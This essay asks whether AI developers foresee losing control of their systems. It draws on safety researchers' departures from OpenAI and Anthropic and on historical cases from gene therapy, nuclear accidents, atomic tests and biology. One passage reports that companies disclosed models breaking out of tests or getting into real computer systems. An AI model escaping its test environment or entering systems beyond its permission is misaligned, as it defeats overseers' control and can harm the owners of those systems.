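People who think AI is dangerous are probably more likely to work at an AI company if they believe they can help control it. Those who think nobody can make it safe have little reason to work there, except perhaps to slow it down. An AI company could therefore employ many people who worry about loss of control but are more optimistic than equally worried outsiders about their own ability to prevent it.

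### People who left

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, whose job was to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI disbanded the team and said it would spread the work across its research groups.

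Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. That August, he estimated that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, had fallen from about 30 to 16. He described people giving up individually rather than walking out together. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and its scientific approach to risk.

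The reasons for leaving varied. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over its alignment work, left for Anthropic the same month to focus on alignment. He said he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to the research. Leike had also gone to Anthropic. Such moves make OpenAI's remaining staff less worried on average, but they don't change the average across AI companies.

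In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The letter listed loss of control of autonomous AI systems among the dangers. The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed.

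OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and a new safety committee on its board. The company had already been criticized for exit agreements under which former employees could lose their shares if they disparaged it. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision. The company released former employees from it.

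Jacob Coxon, who had previously quit OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He posted after both companies disclosed that their models had broken out of tests or got into real computer systems. The headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) refers to three years at "the lab", but according to Mint the three years covered both companies, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months.

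Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, but that people at Anthropic understood it well. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*, he says Anthropic is in a race because its people believe no one else will act responsibly. This is a critic's version of the argument that careful people should build the technology, and he blames competition rather than a failure to take the danger seriously enough. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but he warned that pressure to win would eventually lead companies, including Anthropic, to cut corners.

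According to the Associated Press, Anthropic had recently announced measures to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflict. But Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

### Those who stay

Hubinger agreed with Coxon but stayed at Anthropic, so anyone who assumed that its critics had all left would wrongly count him as confident. The same mistake is possible with OpenAI, because the four signatories of the Right to Warn letter who still worked there all signed anonymously. According to *Gambling with our lives* in The Indian Express, Coxon also said that senior people in the industry tone down in public the fears they express in private. If that is true, even published interviews with those who stayed would understate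 their worry, though outsiders cannot check what he heard.

Leaving also costs money. Coxon said that Anthropic's employees had to stay for six months before their shares began to vest, and he left before any of his did. This makes it more likely that he was sincere, since he gave up shares and had nothing to gain from the company's rising value. But the same incentive might keep equally worried colleagues in their jobs, especially those with more to lose. Others, including the most worried, may stay because they believe that careful people should be the ones to build the technology.

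Departures can also exaggerate disagreement. People leave young, fast-growing companies because they get better offers, are exhausted or have quarrels unrelated to safety. The number of safety researchers who resigned is weak evidence of how many left because the company ignored a danger, unless we also know the turnover in other departments and the reasons given by those who left quietly. Journalists also have more reason to write about a researcher who predicts human extinction than about one who moves to a rival for a higher salary.

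A company's average opinion may barely change even when many worried people leave one team. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees. Thirty work on safety and put the chance of losing control at 50%, while the other 970 put it at 5%. If 14 of the safety staff leave, the average falls only from about 6.4% to 5.7%. The company might still become much worse at anticipating specific failures, because nearly half the people whose job was to look for them have left.

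An anonymous survey of the same employees, repeated every year and continued after they left, could show whether people were becoming more confident or the worried ones were leaving. Leike, Kokotajlo and Coxon had access that outsiders lack, so their accounts of what they saw deserve attention, but we can't infer from them what colleagues who saw the same things and stayed believed.

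## Why do technology communities talk mostly about success?

If Coxon is right that senior people in AI play down their fears in public, a technology community's public statements are a poor guide to what its members believe. Sociologists have studied, mostly in biotechnology and nanotechnology, why developers of new technologies promise so much. Their explanation is that a promise can help the person who makes it long before anyone can check whether it was right, so people can have reason to promise a lot even when they aren't carried away by enthusiasm.

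### How a promise becomes a requirement

*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) treats expectations as statements about a technology's future that guide people's work and attract investment in the present. For example, a forecast that a drug will cure a disease can raise the money to develop it.

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements. Suppose a chemist wins a grant by promising a battery that will double the range of electric cars within five years. A carmaker joins the project, designs a car around the battery and announces a launch date. Doubling the range therefore becomes a target, and rivals adopt it for fear of falling behind. By the fourth year, a half-built factory and several hundred jobs depend on the battery. If the chemist now finds that it occasionally catches fire, she has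 to tell people who have built their plans around it. In the first year, the same finding would have been an ordinary laboratory result. Even if she has been candid from the start, her doubts now have more serious consequences because other people acted on her promise.

According to Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* (2010), promoters make promises persuasive by naming a serious problem and presenting their technology as the solution, which usually means dismissing the alternatives. In the 1980s, for instance, promoters offered genetically modified crops as an answer to world hunger, and molecular biologists portrayed plant breeding as an old technology with no potential left. Alternatives that lose support at this stage may never recover, so the promised technology can become the only practical choice even if it wasn't the best.

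Promoters also appeal to urgency and sometimes to morality. In 2004 a senior US commerce official told a conference that trying to halt progress in nanotechnology would be "unethical", since the technology might feed the hungry and enable the blind to see. Anyone who then raised a safety problem risked appearing to oppose those benefits.

Promises about a technology can also affect how people think about controlling it. According to Joly, promoters tell investors and patent offices that a technology is radically new, but tell worried members of the public that it is nothing unusual. If it really is new, nobody has much experience of how it goes wrong. Yet promoters tend to overstate how much control it gives them. For example, they described genetic engineering as cleaner and more precise than plant breeding, relying on a picture of genes that Joly considers outdated.

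Most of this evidence comes from case studies of widely publicised fields, so it shows how promises can put people who express doubt at a disadvantage, but not how often this happens.

### Do they believe what they promise?

People may promise more than they expect to deliver. Suppose a funder assumes that applicants claim twice their real chance of success, and so halves whatever they claim. A scientist who thinks her chance is 30% then has to write 60% to be judged fairly, because the funder would read 30% as 15%.

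For *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in humans. In the early 1990s, researchers hoped that genetically modifying pigs would stop the human immune system from rejecting their organs, and one British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. Researchers then found further immune barriers, and by the time of the interviews most people had lowered their expectations.

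One biotechnology researcher said that people were after money and that "the pressure is to hype". Brown and Michael suggest that scientists can be cautious as researchers and confident as entrepreneurs without feeling any contradiction. In terms of MacKenzie's certainty trough, the same person has the doubts of a technology's maker in the laboratory and the confidence of a committed user in front of investors. Entrepreneurs can also profit immediately from a rising share price, while investors and patients bear most of the harm if the technology later fails.

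Other interviewees seem to have believed the promises. A kidney surgeon admitted expecting much faster progress, as many colleagues had. A government regulator recalled that whole-organ transplants had seemed "just round the corner". The surgeon still expected stem cells to avoid such problems, because putting a pig's kidney into a person was "unnatural", but the biotechnology researcher expected stem cells to meet the same obstacles. The interviewees were recalling opinions from about ten years earlier, and disappointment since then may have changed their memories. Letters they wrote in 1993 would be better evidence of what they believed.

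This difference matters for safety because a scientist who believes her own exaggerated promises may not plan for failure. One who exaggerates only in public can still plan for it in the laboratory, though regulators and patients who believe her may not.

### Gene therapy in the 1990s

Gene therapy treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells, often using a modified virus to carry it. Doctors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave the first patients gene-modified cells in 1990. In WHYY's *In clinical trials, the fate of Jesse Gelsinger echoes still*, Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, remembered gene therapy as "the next big thing." Time's *Has Gene Therapy Stalled?* lists drug companies that bought or invested in gene therapy firms. Gene transfer experiments had included 597 people by June 1995, when the NIH was spending about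 $200 million a year on related research.

NIH director Harold Varmus commissioned a review of gene therapy research, partly out of concern about "hyperbolic claims by overly enthusiastic scientists and the journalists who listen to them", Strickland reported for BioWorld. The review panel wrote in *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment* (Orkin and Motulsky, 1995) that no gene therapy trial had definitively shown that the treatment worked. Most trials were small tests of safety and feasibility that lacked the controls needed to measure a benefit. Yet researchers and their sponsors had oversold the results so much that many people thought gene therapy was further developed than it was. The panel worried that people with cystic fibrosis might take less care of their lungs because they expected a cure soon.

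The panel also saw signs that institutions were starting to feel they had to take up gene therapy. It told the heads of NIH institutes to resist pressure to fund the research merely to round out their portfolios or compete with other institutes. It warned that companies might use premature trials and uncritical reports of their results to attract investors. In their enthusiasm to start trials, researchers had neglected basic questions about how diseases work. Those treating cystic fibrosis had also underestimated how strongly the body would react to adenovirus, a type of cold virus that they used to deliver genes.

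The NIH gene therapy panel unanimously saw extraordinary long-term potential in the field and wanted human studies to continue, partly because animal experiments couldn't answer every question. Even so, some industry researchers objected to the tone of the panel's report, according to Kathryn Brown's *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

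Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old with a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up. Diet and drugs generally controlled it. In September 1999 he joined a University of Pennsylvania trial meant to find a safe dose of an adenovirus vector, not to treat him. Doctors infused the vector into the artery that supplies the liver, which set off a massive immune reaction, and he died four days later. This was a small-scale loss of control because the doctors could neither remove the virus nor stop the reaction.

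The researchers had foreseen the general danger. Their consent form warned that the virus might inflame the liver, which could be life-threatening. Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* describes more specific warning signs that became known later. Some earlier participants had developed liver toxicity severe enough that, under the trial's own rules, the team should have paused the study. The team also failed to report the toxicity immediately to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). On the day of the infusion, Gelsinger's liver was not working well enough for him to qualify for the trial.

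Some monkeys given a higher dose of the vector had suffered liver failure and died. Researchers did not tell participants about these deaths or the serious side effects in earlier participants. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*, the trial's sponsors filed a report on 27 October 1999 on two monkey deaths in a similar study, nearly a year after the animal study ended and almost six weeks after Gelsinger died.

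The monkeys' deaths were a weaker warning than they sound, because the dose that killed them was roughly 17 times Gelsinger's per kilogram of body weight. Monkeys given his dose had only minor liver toxicity, and another participant had already received the same dose without a life-threatening reaction. The university maintained that nobody could have foreseen Gelsinger's death from the available scientific information. That may be true of the immune reaction that killed him. But the team carried on after liver toxicity in participants exceeded its own limit, much as NASA kept flying after O-ring damage exceeded its limit.

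James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute and helped design the trial, had co-founded a company called Genovo with the rights to market his discoveries. He and his family owned 30% of it, the university owned 3.2%, and Genovo gave the institute more than $4 million a year. In 1995 the university's conflict-of-interest committee asked how Wilson could avoid a conflict when making decisions that affected the company. The draft minutes also include the question of how he and the university could avoid liability if a patient died, but the final minutes omit it. The committee let him keep his shares but removed their voting rights and barred him from the company's scientific advisory board. The consent form disclosed the financial interests in one sentence, without their size.

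Wilson said the prospect of financial gain did not influence any clinical decision. An outside panel appointed by the university's president advised that shareholdings like these might be unwise even if they had no practical effect. In 2005 the researchers and their institutions settled civil charges with the government without accepting its allegations.

### How much did enthusiasm explain?

The 1995 report is good evidence that enthusiasm led researchers to rush gene therapy into human trials before they understood their vectors, but it is weaker evidence about why Gelsinger died. Financial interests or careless record-keeping could also explain why a team missed warnings or reported them late, and none of the inquiries measured how much each contributed.

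Regulators made some of the important decisions. In 1995 members of the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee questioned the plan to infuse the vector directly into the liver's blood supply, and the researchers agreed to put it into the general bloodstream instead. The FDA had them reverse this change in 1997, and nobody told the NIH committee. The FDA reasoned that the vector would travel to the liver anyway and that it was safer to put it there directly.

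Strickland also reports that in mid-1999 Varmus told gene therapists that their field had responded to the review by doing more basic research and sharing data in a more restrained way. Gelsinger died a few months later. More modest claims evidently did not ensure that every team followed its own stopping rules.

After Gelsinger's death, the NIH and the FDA reminded researchers to report serious adverse events in gene therapy trials. The NIH soon received nearly 700 reports, some about deaths that had occurred before his. Until it received these reports, the NIH could not check them for patterns. Many participants in these trials were already gravely ill, so the treatment did not necessarily cause the events reported.

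Talk of success did mislead Gelsinger's father, Paul. His conversations with one of the researchers had convinced him that the treatment was working, and he defended the team after his son died. Three months later, at a public meeting of the NIH committee, he learned that the treatment had never shown a benefit in humans. The 1995 panel had warned about this kind of misunderstanding.

Gene therapy eventually worked for some diseases, and in 2017 the FDA approved a treatment for an inherited form of blindness. The promises of the 1990s were more premature than false, but that distinction was little help to patients deciding then whether to join a trial.

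### The failures that researchers don't study

People who study innovation can also pay too much attention to success. Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* became a standard book on how new ideas spread, criticised his own field for "pro-innovation bias", the assumption that an innovation should spread quickly to everyone and that nobody should reject or alter it. The bias arises partly because organisations promoting an innovation often pay for the research, and partly because failed products leave few users or sales figures to study.

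In his doctoral research in 1954, Rogers scored Iowa farmers on how readily they adopted practices that agricultural experts recommended, including chemical weedkillers and fertilisers. One farmer refused the chemicals because he believed they were killing his neighbours' earthworms and songbirds. He got the lowest score, and Rogers classed him as a laggard. Rogers later recognised that the man had been an organic farmer ahead of his time.

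Studying only successes can make confidence look more useful than it is. If the founders of 100 technologies are all equally confident and 20 of the technologies succeed, someone who studies only those 20 will find a confident founder every time and miss the equally confident founders of the 80 that failed. A community that learns its history this way will hear much more about doubters who were wrong than about doubters who were right.

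### When a warning is also an advertisement

Technology communities also talk about danger, which can serve the same purpose as talk of success. In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on hype. Such critics accept promoters' claims about how powerful a technology is but call it terrible instead of wonderful. For instance, someone who warns that designer babies will split humanity into castes assumes that scientists will be able to design babies.

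Vinsel was mainly criticising academics and journalists, but the people who build a technology can benefit in the same way. A company that calls its product almost too powerful to control is also telling customers that the product is powerful. Some critics say AI leaders' public warnings have this effect.

Joly argues that big promises provoke big fears, and that each side then becomes trapped by its own exaggerations. The debate about tiny robots overrunning the world drew attention to nanotechnology, but it had little to do with the research scientists were doing. Such warnings may even make it harder to anticipate specific problems if they distract people from more ordinary questions, such as what happens when a worker inhales nanoparticles.

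A warning can be both sincere and good publicity, so a speaker who benefits from it may still believe it. Her actions are better evidence when heeding the warning would go against her interests. As an invented example, suppose half the executives who warn about their own products are sincere. If all the sincere ones would repeat the warning in an interview, and so would 90% of the others, hearing it there raises the chance that an executive is sincere only from 50% to 53%. If 40% of the sincere executives would delay a profitable launch for safety, but only 5% of the others would, a delay raises the chance to 89%. Real companies also delay products for commercial reasons, so outsiders would need to know what had gone wrong in testing to tell whether a delay was for safety.

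Comparing what the speaker tells different audiences also helps. Someone who tells legislators that a product may escape control, but assures investors that it is under control, is misleading at least one of the two groups. A warning is more convincing if it matches the company's internal documents and includes a fault in the company's current product that others can check.

Even a specific warning may require little sacrifice. The Pennsylvania researchers could name liver failure on their consent form without delaying the trial. Pausing the trial when participants showed severe liver toxicity would have delayed it, so their failure to pause is better evidence than the form of how much weight they gave the danger.

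## Did the builders of earlier technologies foresee losing control?

Years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear engineers were studying how reactors might melt down, but they paid little attention to the kind of accident that happened there. Some physicists and biologists have warned about their own work before it hurt anyone. Comparing these communities may show what leads people to look for a danger, but the comparison is tricky because people usually choose which cases to study after learning how they ended.

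### Estimating the chance of a meltdown

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know how likely a serious reactor accident was. There had been too few to base an estimate on past accidents, so a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen started with possible faults, such as a burst pipe, and estimated how likely each safety system was to work from the failure rates of its parts. Stephen Hanauer, an official involved in planning the study, had doubts from the start. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he wondered, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

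In this 1975 study, Rasmussen's team rated a nuclear plant as less likely to kill the average citizen than a falling meteorite. Two years later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor regulation, asked seven experts with widely differing views on nuclear safety to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called it an honest effort and a substantial advance. They could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Harold Lewis, the group's chairman, agreed that the findings might be right even though nobody could check them.

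One source of uncertainty was common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several supposedly independent parts. Suppose a plant has two backup generators, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both will fail 1 time in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flood has disabled both, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000. An analyst who forgot the flood would underestimate the risk by a factor of 11, even with the right figure for each generator.

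Lewis and colleagues thought the study might have underestimated such failures. But Rasmussen's team had given no credit to operators who improvise, as those at Browns Ferry in Alabama did in 1975 after a fire burned through control cables. Analysts at Science Applications, a research company, argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* that the study's average figure was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and that its error ranges were too narrow by a factor of 13. A study can therefore be overconfident in its estimates without being optimistic about the danger. The team's handling of critics is harder to defend, since reviewers found that its staff had sometimes ignored or evaded good objections, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission document.

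Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, human errors and disturbances such as a failed pump contributed substantially to the risk of a reactor accident. In September 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation adequately reflected this finding. All three dangers played a part at Three Mile Island six months later. Because the complaint came before the accident, it is good evidence that regulators gave these dangers too little weight.

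### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the flow. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The control panel showed the reactor's pressure and temperature but did not directly show that the water was turning to steam. About half the core melted, although the building around the reactor kept in most of the radioactive material.

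The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But it traced their mistake to poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. It also found that after years in which nuclear plants had apparently hurt no member of the public, the belief that they were safe enough "grew into a conviction".

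The engineers had studied the sudden break of a huge pipe in great detail, and they assumed that if a plant could survive that, they didn't need to worry about smaller accidents. But a small leak develops slowly enough for operators to make it better or worse, whereas a large break happens so fast that automatic equipment has to deal with it. Roger Mattson, an NRC official, testified that his colleagues had thought of the operator as "a force for good", so leaving operators out of a safety analysis seemed cautious.

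An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the steam system for the reactor at Three Mile Island, foresaw the crucial operator mistake in the accident there. He had studied an earlier incident in which operators wrongly turned off the emergency cooling. He wrote that they had been lucky, that the same mistake in other circumstances could cause a very serious accident, and that operators needed clear instructions. Nobody had issued those instructions when the accident began thirteen months later.

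Conviction is one explanation for this, and poor communication is another. In MIT Technology Review's *Sustainable Energy*, Kemeny recalls a man who had banned engineers from training operators because people couldn't understand the engineers. Promotion of the nuclear industry may also have contributed. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, one commissioner of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) thought the agency was still geared to nurturing a growing industry. The NRC could also label a safety problem shared by several plants "generic" and then license each plant without solving it.

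Experts also overestimated some dangers. That weekend, NRC officials mistakenly believed that a hydrogen bubble was about to explode inside the reactor, and they discussed a major evacuation. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island later cited a projection of 0.7 extra cancers among the two million people living within 50 miles, about 325,000 of whom would die of cancer anyway. The strong building around the reactor partly made up for the failure to anticipate this accident, because its designers could build it without predicting exactly how the core would melt.

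### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake damaged the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup power supplies. Without power for cooling, three reactor cores melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Yukiya Amano, who headed the International Atomic Energy Agency, wrote in its report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) that a major reason for the accident was the widespread assumption in Japan that its nuclear plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable". Neither the regulators nor the government challenged this assumption.

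The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant left generous margins for shaking, and there were no signs that the earthquake itself affected the main safety features. But they left no comparable margin for flooding. They relied mainly on historical records, and Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake credible off that coast, although similar places elsewhere had experienced earthquakes that large in recent decades. Earthquake scientists made the same mistake, so enthusiasm for nuclear power is a poor explanation for it.

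The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), also had a more specific warning. Before the accident, it ran a trial calculation using an earthquake model that a government body had proposed in 2002, and the resulting flood levels were similar to those of March 2011. TEPCO was still evaluating the question when the tsunami came, and it had added no further protection. The water disabled several layers of safety equipment at once, a common-cause failure like the flooded generators in the invented example.

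Japanese judges have disagreed about how much this warning proves. In 2022 a court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in damages. A higher court overturned that order in 2025, and criminal courts acquitted former executives of negligence.

A tsunami about 13 metres high also hit the Onagawa plant, which was further north and closer to the earthquake, but the plant shut down safely. It stood almost 15 metres above sea level, reportedly because Yanosuke Hirai, an engineer at the company that built it, knew of a great tsunami in the year 869 and insisted on the height. Hirai presumably expected nuclear power to succeed, but he still planned for a large wave.

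### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. At a high enough temperature, nitrogen nuclei in the air can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, the reaction might spread around the world. Another physicist, Hans Bethe, soon concluded that this could not happen, and others checked the problem before the first bomb test in July 1945.

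Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a version of the argument in 1946. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would produce with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. If the losses are larger at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Where they were unsure of a figure, they chose a value that made a runaway reaction more likely, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react very readily when they collided.

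The calculated energy losses always exceeded the gains, but just above 100 billion degrees they were only 1.6 times as large. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and the physicists had found another effect that would drain more energy from a very large fireball. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no such chain of reactions was "likely to be started". The physicists also admitted that their argument was complex, lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and needed more work. In 1979 two physicists at another weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

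This is an unusually good example of people anticipating a specific danger. The physicists named a mechanism, worked out what it would require, and used pessimistic assumptions in their calculation. Teller, who first asked the question, was also the hydrogen bomb's most determined promoter, so his enthusiasm did not stop him from imagining a catastrophe.

The calculation is weaker evidence that the scientists would have acted if it had shown a danger. Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, later said it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, but given the calculation's result, he never had to choose. The work was also secret, so few people outside the project could check it.

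The weapon designers asked about one danger but still missed others. In 1954, they expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute very little. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

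In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned an experiment that could have put DNA from a monkey virus into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at another laboratory, heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria got out. Berg thought escaped bacteria were unlikely to harm anyone, but he could not rule out harm, and he postponed the experiment.

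By 1974 recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, had become easy enough for many laboratories to make. That July, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the second would have added DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

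In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. One proposal was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which would offer some protection even against dangers nobody had thought of.

The meeting's organisers concentrated on accidents and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Around the same time, the Soviet Union was secretly starting a programme to use genetic engineering in weapons. The scientists had a good answer to the risk of escapes from a careful laboratory, but it did not apply to people who wanted to cause harm.

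Critics also objected that scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976, when Harvard University planned a new laboratory for this work, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier experiments and appointed a board of local residents from outside the field to study them. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the experiments go ahead with some extra precautions.

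Federal officials relaxed the rules within a few years, as evidence accumulated that the laboratory bacteria were less dangerous than some had feared. A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, tentatively counts the pause as successful risk management but allows that the scientists may have taken a dangerous step and been lucky. Because nothing went wrong, it is hard to tell whether the precautions worked or the danger was exaggerated.

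### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet made. Many biological molecules have two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would have these reversed. The immune system recognises many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so it might fail to detect or destroy a mirror bacterium. Viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it either.

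The scientists thought that mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through ecosystems with little to stop them. In a technical report of about 300 pages, they argued that a mirror bacterium could live on nutrients that have no handedness, or that somebody could engineer it to eat ordinary sugars. This addressed an earlier reassurance that it might starve because much of its food would have the wrong handedness. They expected that making one would take at least a decade, and recommended that nobody attempt it or fund the attempt unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe.

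Some of the signatories had wanted to build mirror life. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up. Specialists in immunity and ecology also signed, and their knowledge mattered because someone who knows how to build a cell may not know how a body would fight it.

Scientists discussed the warning at an anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, and at meetings in Paris and Manchester later that year. Much of the debate since has been about where research should stop. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and they might make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the machine that a mirror cell would need to make its proteins, could help chemists make such drugs, but it would also bring researchers closer to making mirror bacteria. A ban on the final step alone would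 still allow most of the work leading up to it.

Nobody is known to have made a mirror bacterium, but this is little evidence of whether the warning worked, since nobody expected one by now. It will be better tested if the work becomes cheap and a laboratory or company has something to gain from it.

### What made the difference?

The warnings differed in how much people would have had to give up to act on them, whether anyone could calculate the danger, and who was likely to suffer first.

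| Danger | Cost of acting on the warning | Could people calculate it? | Who would suffer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators cut off emergency cooling | New instructions and training | Only roughly | Plant staff and neighbours |
| A tsunami floods Fukushima Daiichi | Flood protection at a working plant | Wave heights better than their frequency | Plant staff and neighbours |
| A bomb ignites the atmosphere | A few physicists' time, unless the answer was bad | Yes, within limits | Everyone, including the physicists |
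| Recombinant bacteria escape | Months of delay and safer laboratories | No | Probably laboratory staff |
| Mirror bacteria escape | Giving up a distant research goal | No | Probably laboratory staff |

Money already spent explains some of the pattern. Berg and his colleagues called for their pause before a biotechnology industry grew up around recombinant DNA. By the time of Three Mile Island, the United States had 72 operating reactors and had issued construction permits for 92 more. *Social Control of Technological Risks* discusses the work of David Collingridge, who argued that this is a general problem. People can still change a technology while it is new, but they do not know its dangers until too many interests depend on it. At Three Mile Island, though, clear instructions to operators would have cost very little, so the money invested in reactors cannot easily explain why nobody sent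 them.

Rivalry does not prevent people from looking for danger, at least when looking does little to slow their work. The physicists believed they were racing Germany, but they still checked whether the atmosphere could burn. Berg's pause did delay experiments, but he asked every laboratory to stop at the same time, so none had to let its rivals get ahead. The pause was also fairly easy to organise. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that public agencies pay for much scientific research and can attach conditions to the money, and that researchers in a small field tend to know one another.

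The physicists benefited from being able to calculate the danger by comparing energy gained with energy lost. Rasmussen's team could calculate too, but some of their inputs, such as how often operators make mistakes, were much less certain. The biologists at Asilomar had no convincing number and relied on containment instead. I suspect a precise-looking estimate sometimes reassures people more than no estimate, although these cases can't prove it.

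People also have a reason to care about dangers that would reach them first. Laboratory staff would probably have been the first to catch any disease that Berg's bacteria could cause. But nobody had given the operators at Three Mile Island, who were closest to the reactor, the information they needed to protect themselves or their neighbours.

Outside advice helped most when it reached someone who could act on it. Pollack telephoned the man planning the experiment, and immunologists worked directly with the people trying to build mirror cells. TEPCO had an outside model of the earthquake danger, but Japanese regulations did not require the company to reassess the plant regularly. An outsider may also raise a worry that proves unfounded but still deserves an answer. In 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who admitted he knew little about nuclear physics, worried that an underwater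 bomb test might start a fusion reaction in the sea.

Enthusiasm does not separate the cases well. Teller wanted a hydrogen bomb, Berg wanted to do his experiment and Adamala had hoped to make a mirror cell. All three took a danger seriously, although somebody else had to point it out to Berg. The cases differ in nearly every respect, which makes it harder to judge how much each factor matters.

### Knowing how the story ends

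Hindsight bias can make the warnings before an accident look clearer than they did at the time. In one 1975 experiment to test for it, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had students read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He did not tell some of them the outcome. He told each of four other groups that a different outcome had occurred, such as a British victory or a stalemate.

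All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. Students told that the Gurkhas had won also rated a Gurkha victory as more likely than the uninformed students did. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but they still rated the reported outcome as more likely, so deciding to ignore an outcome isn't enough to remove its influence.

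The Kemeny Commission wrote that an accident like Three Mile Island was "eventually inevitable". The commission had found serious faults, but it made this judgement within months of the accident, when it was easiest to see the accident as inevitable.

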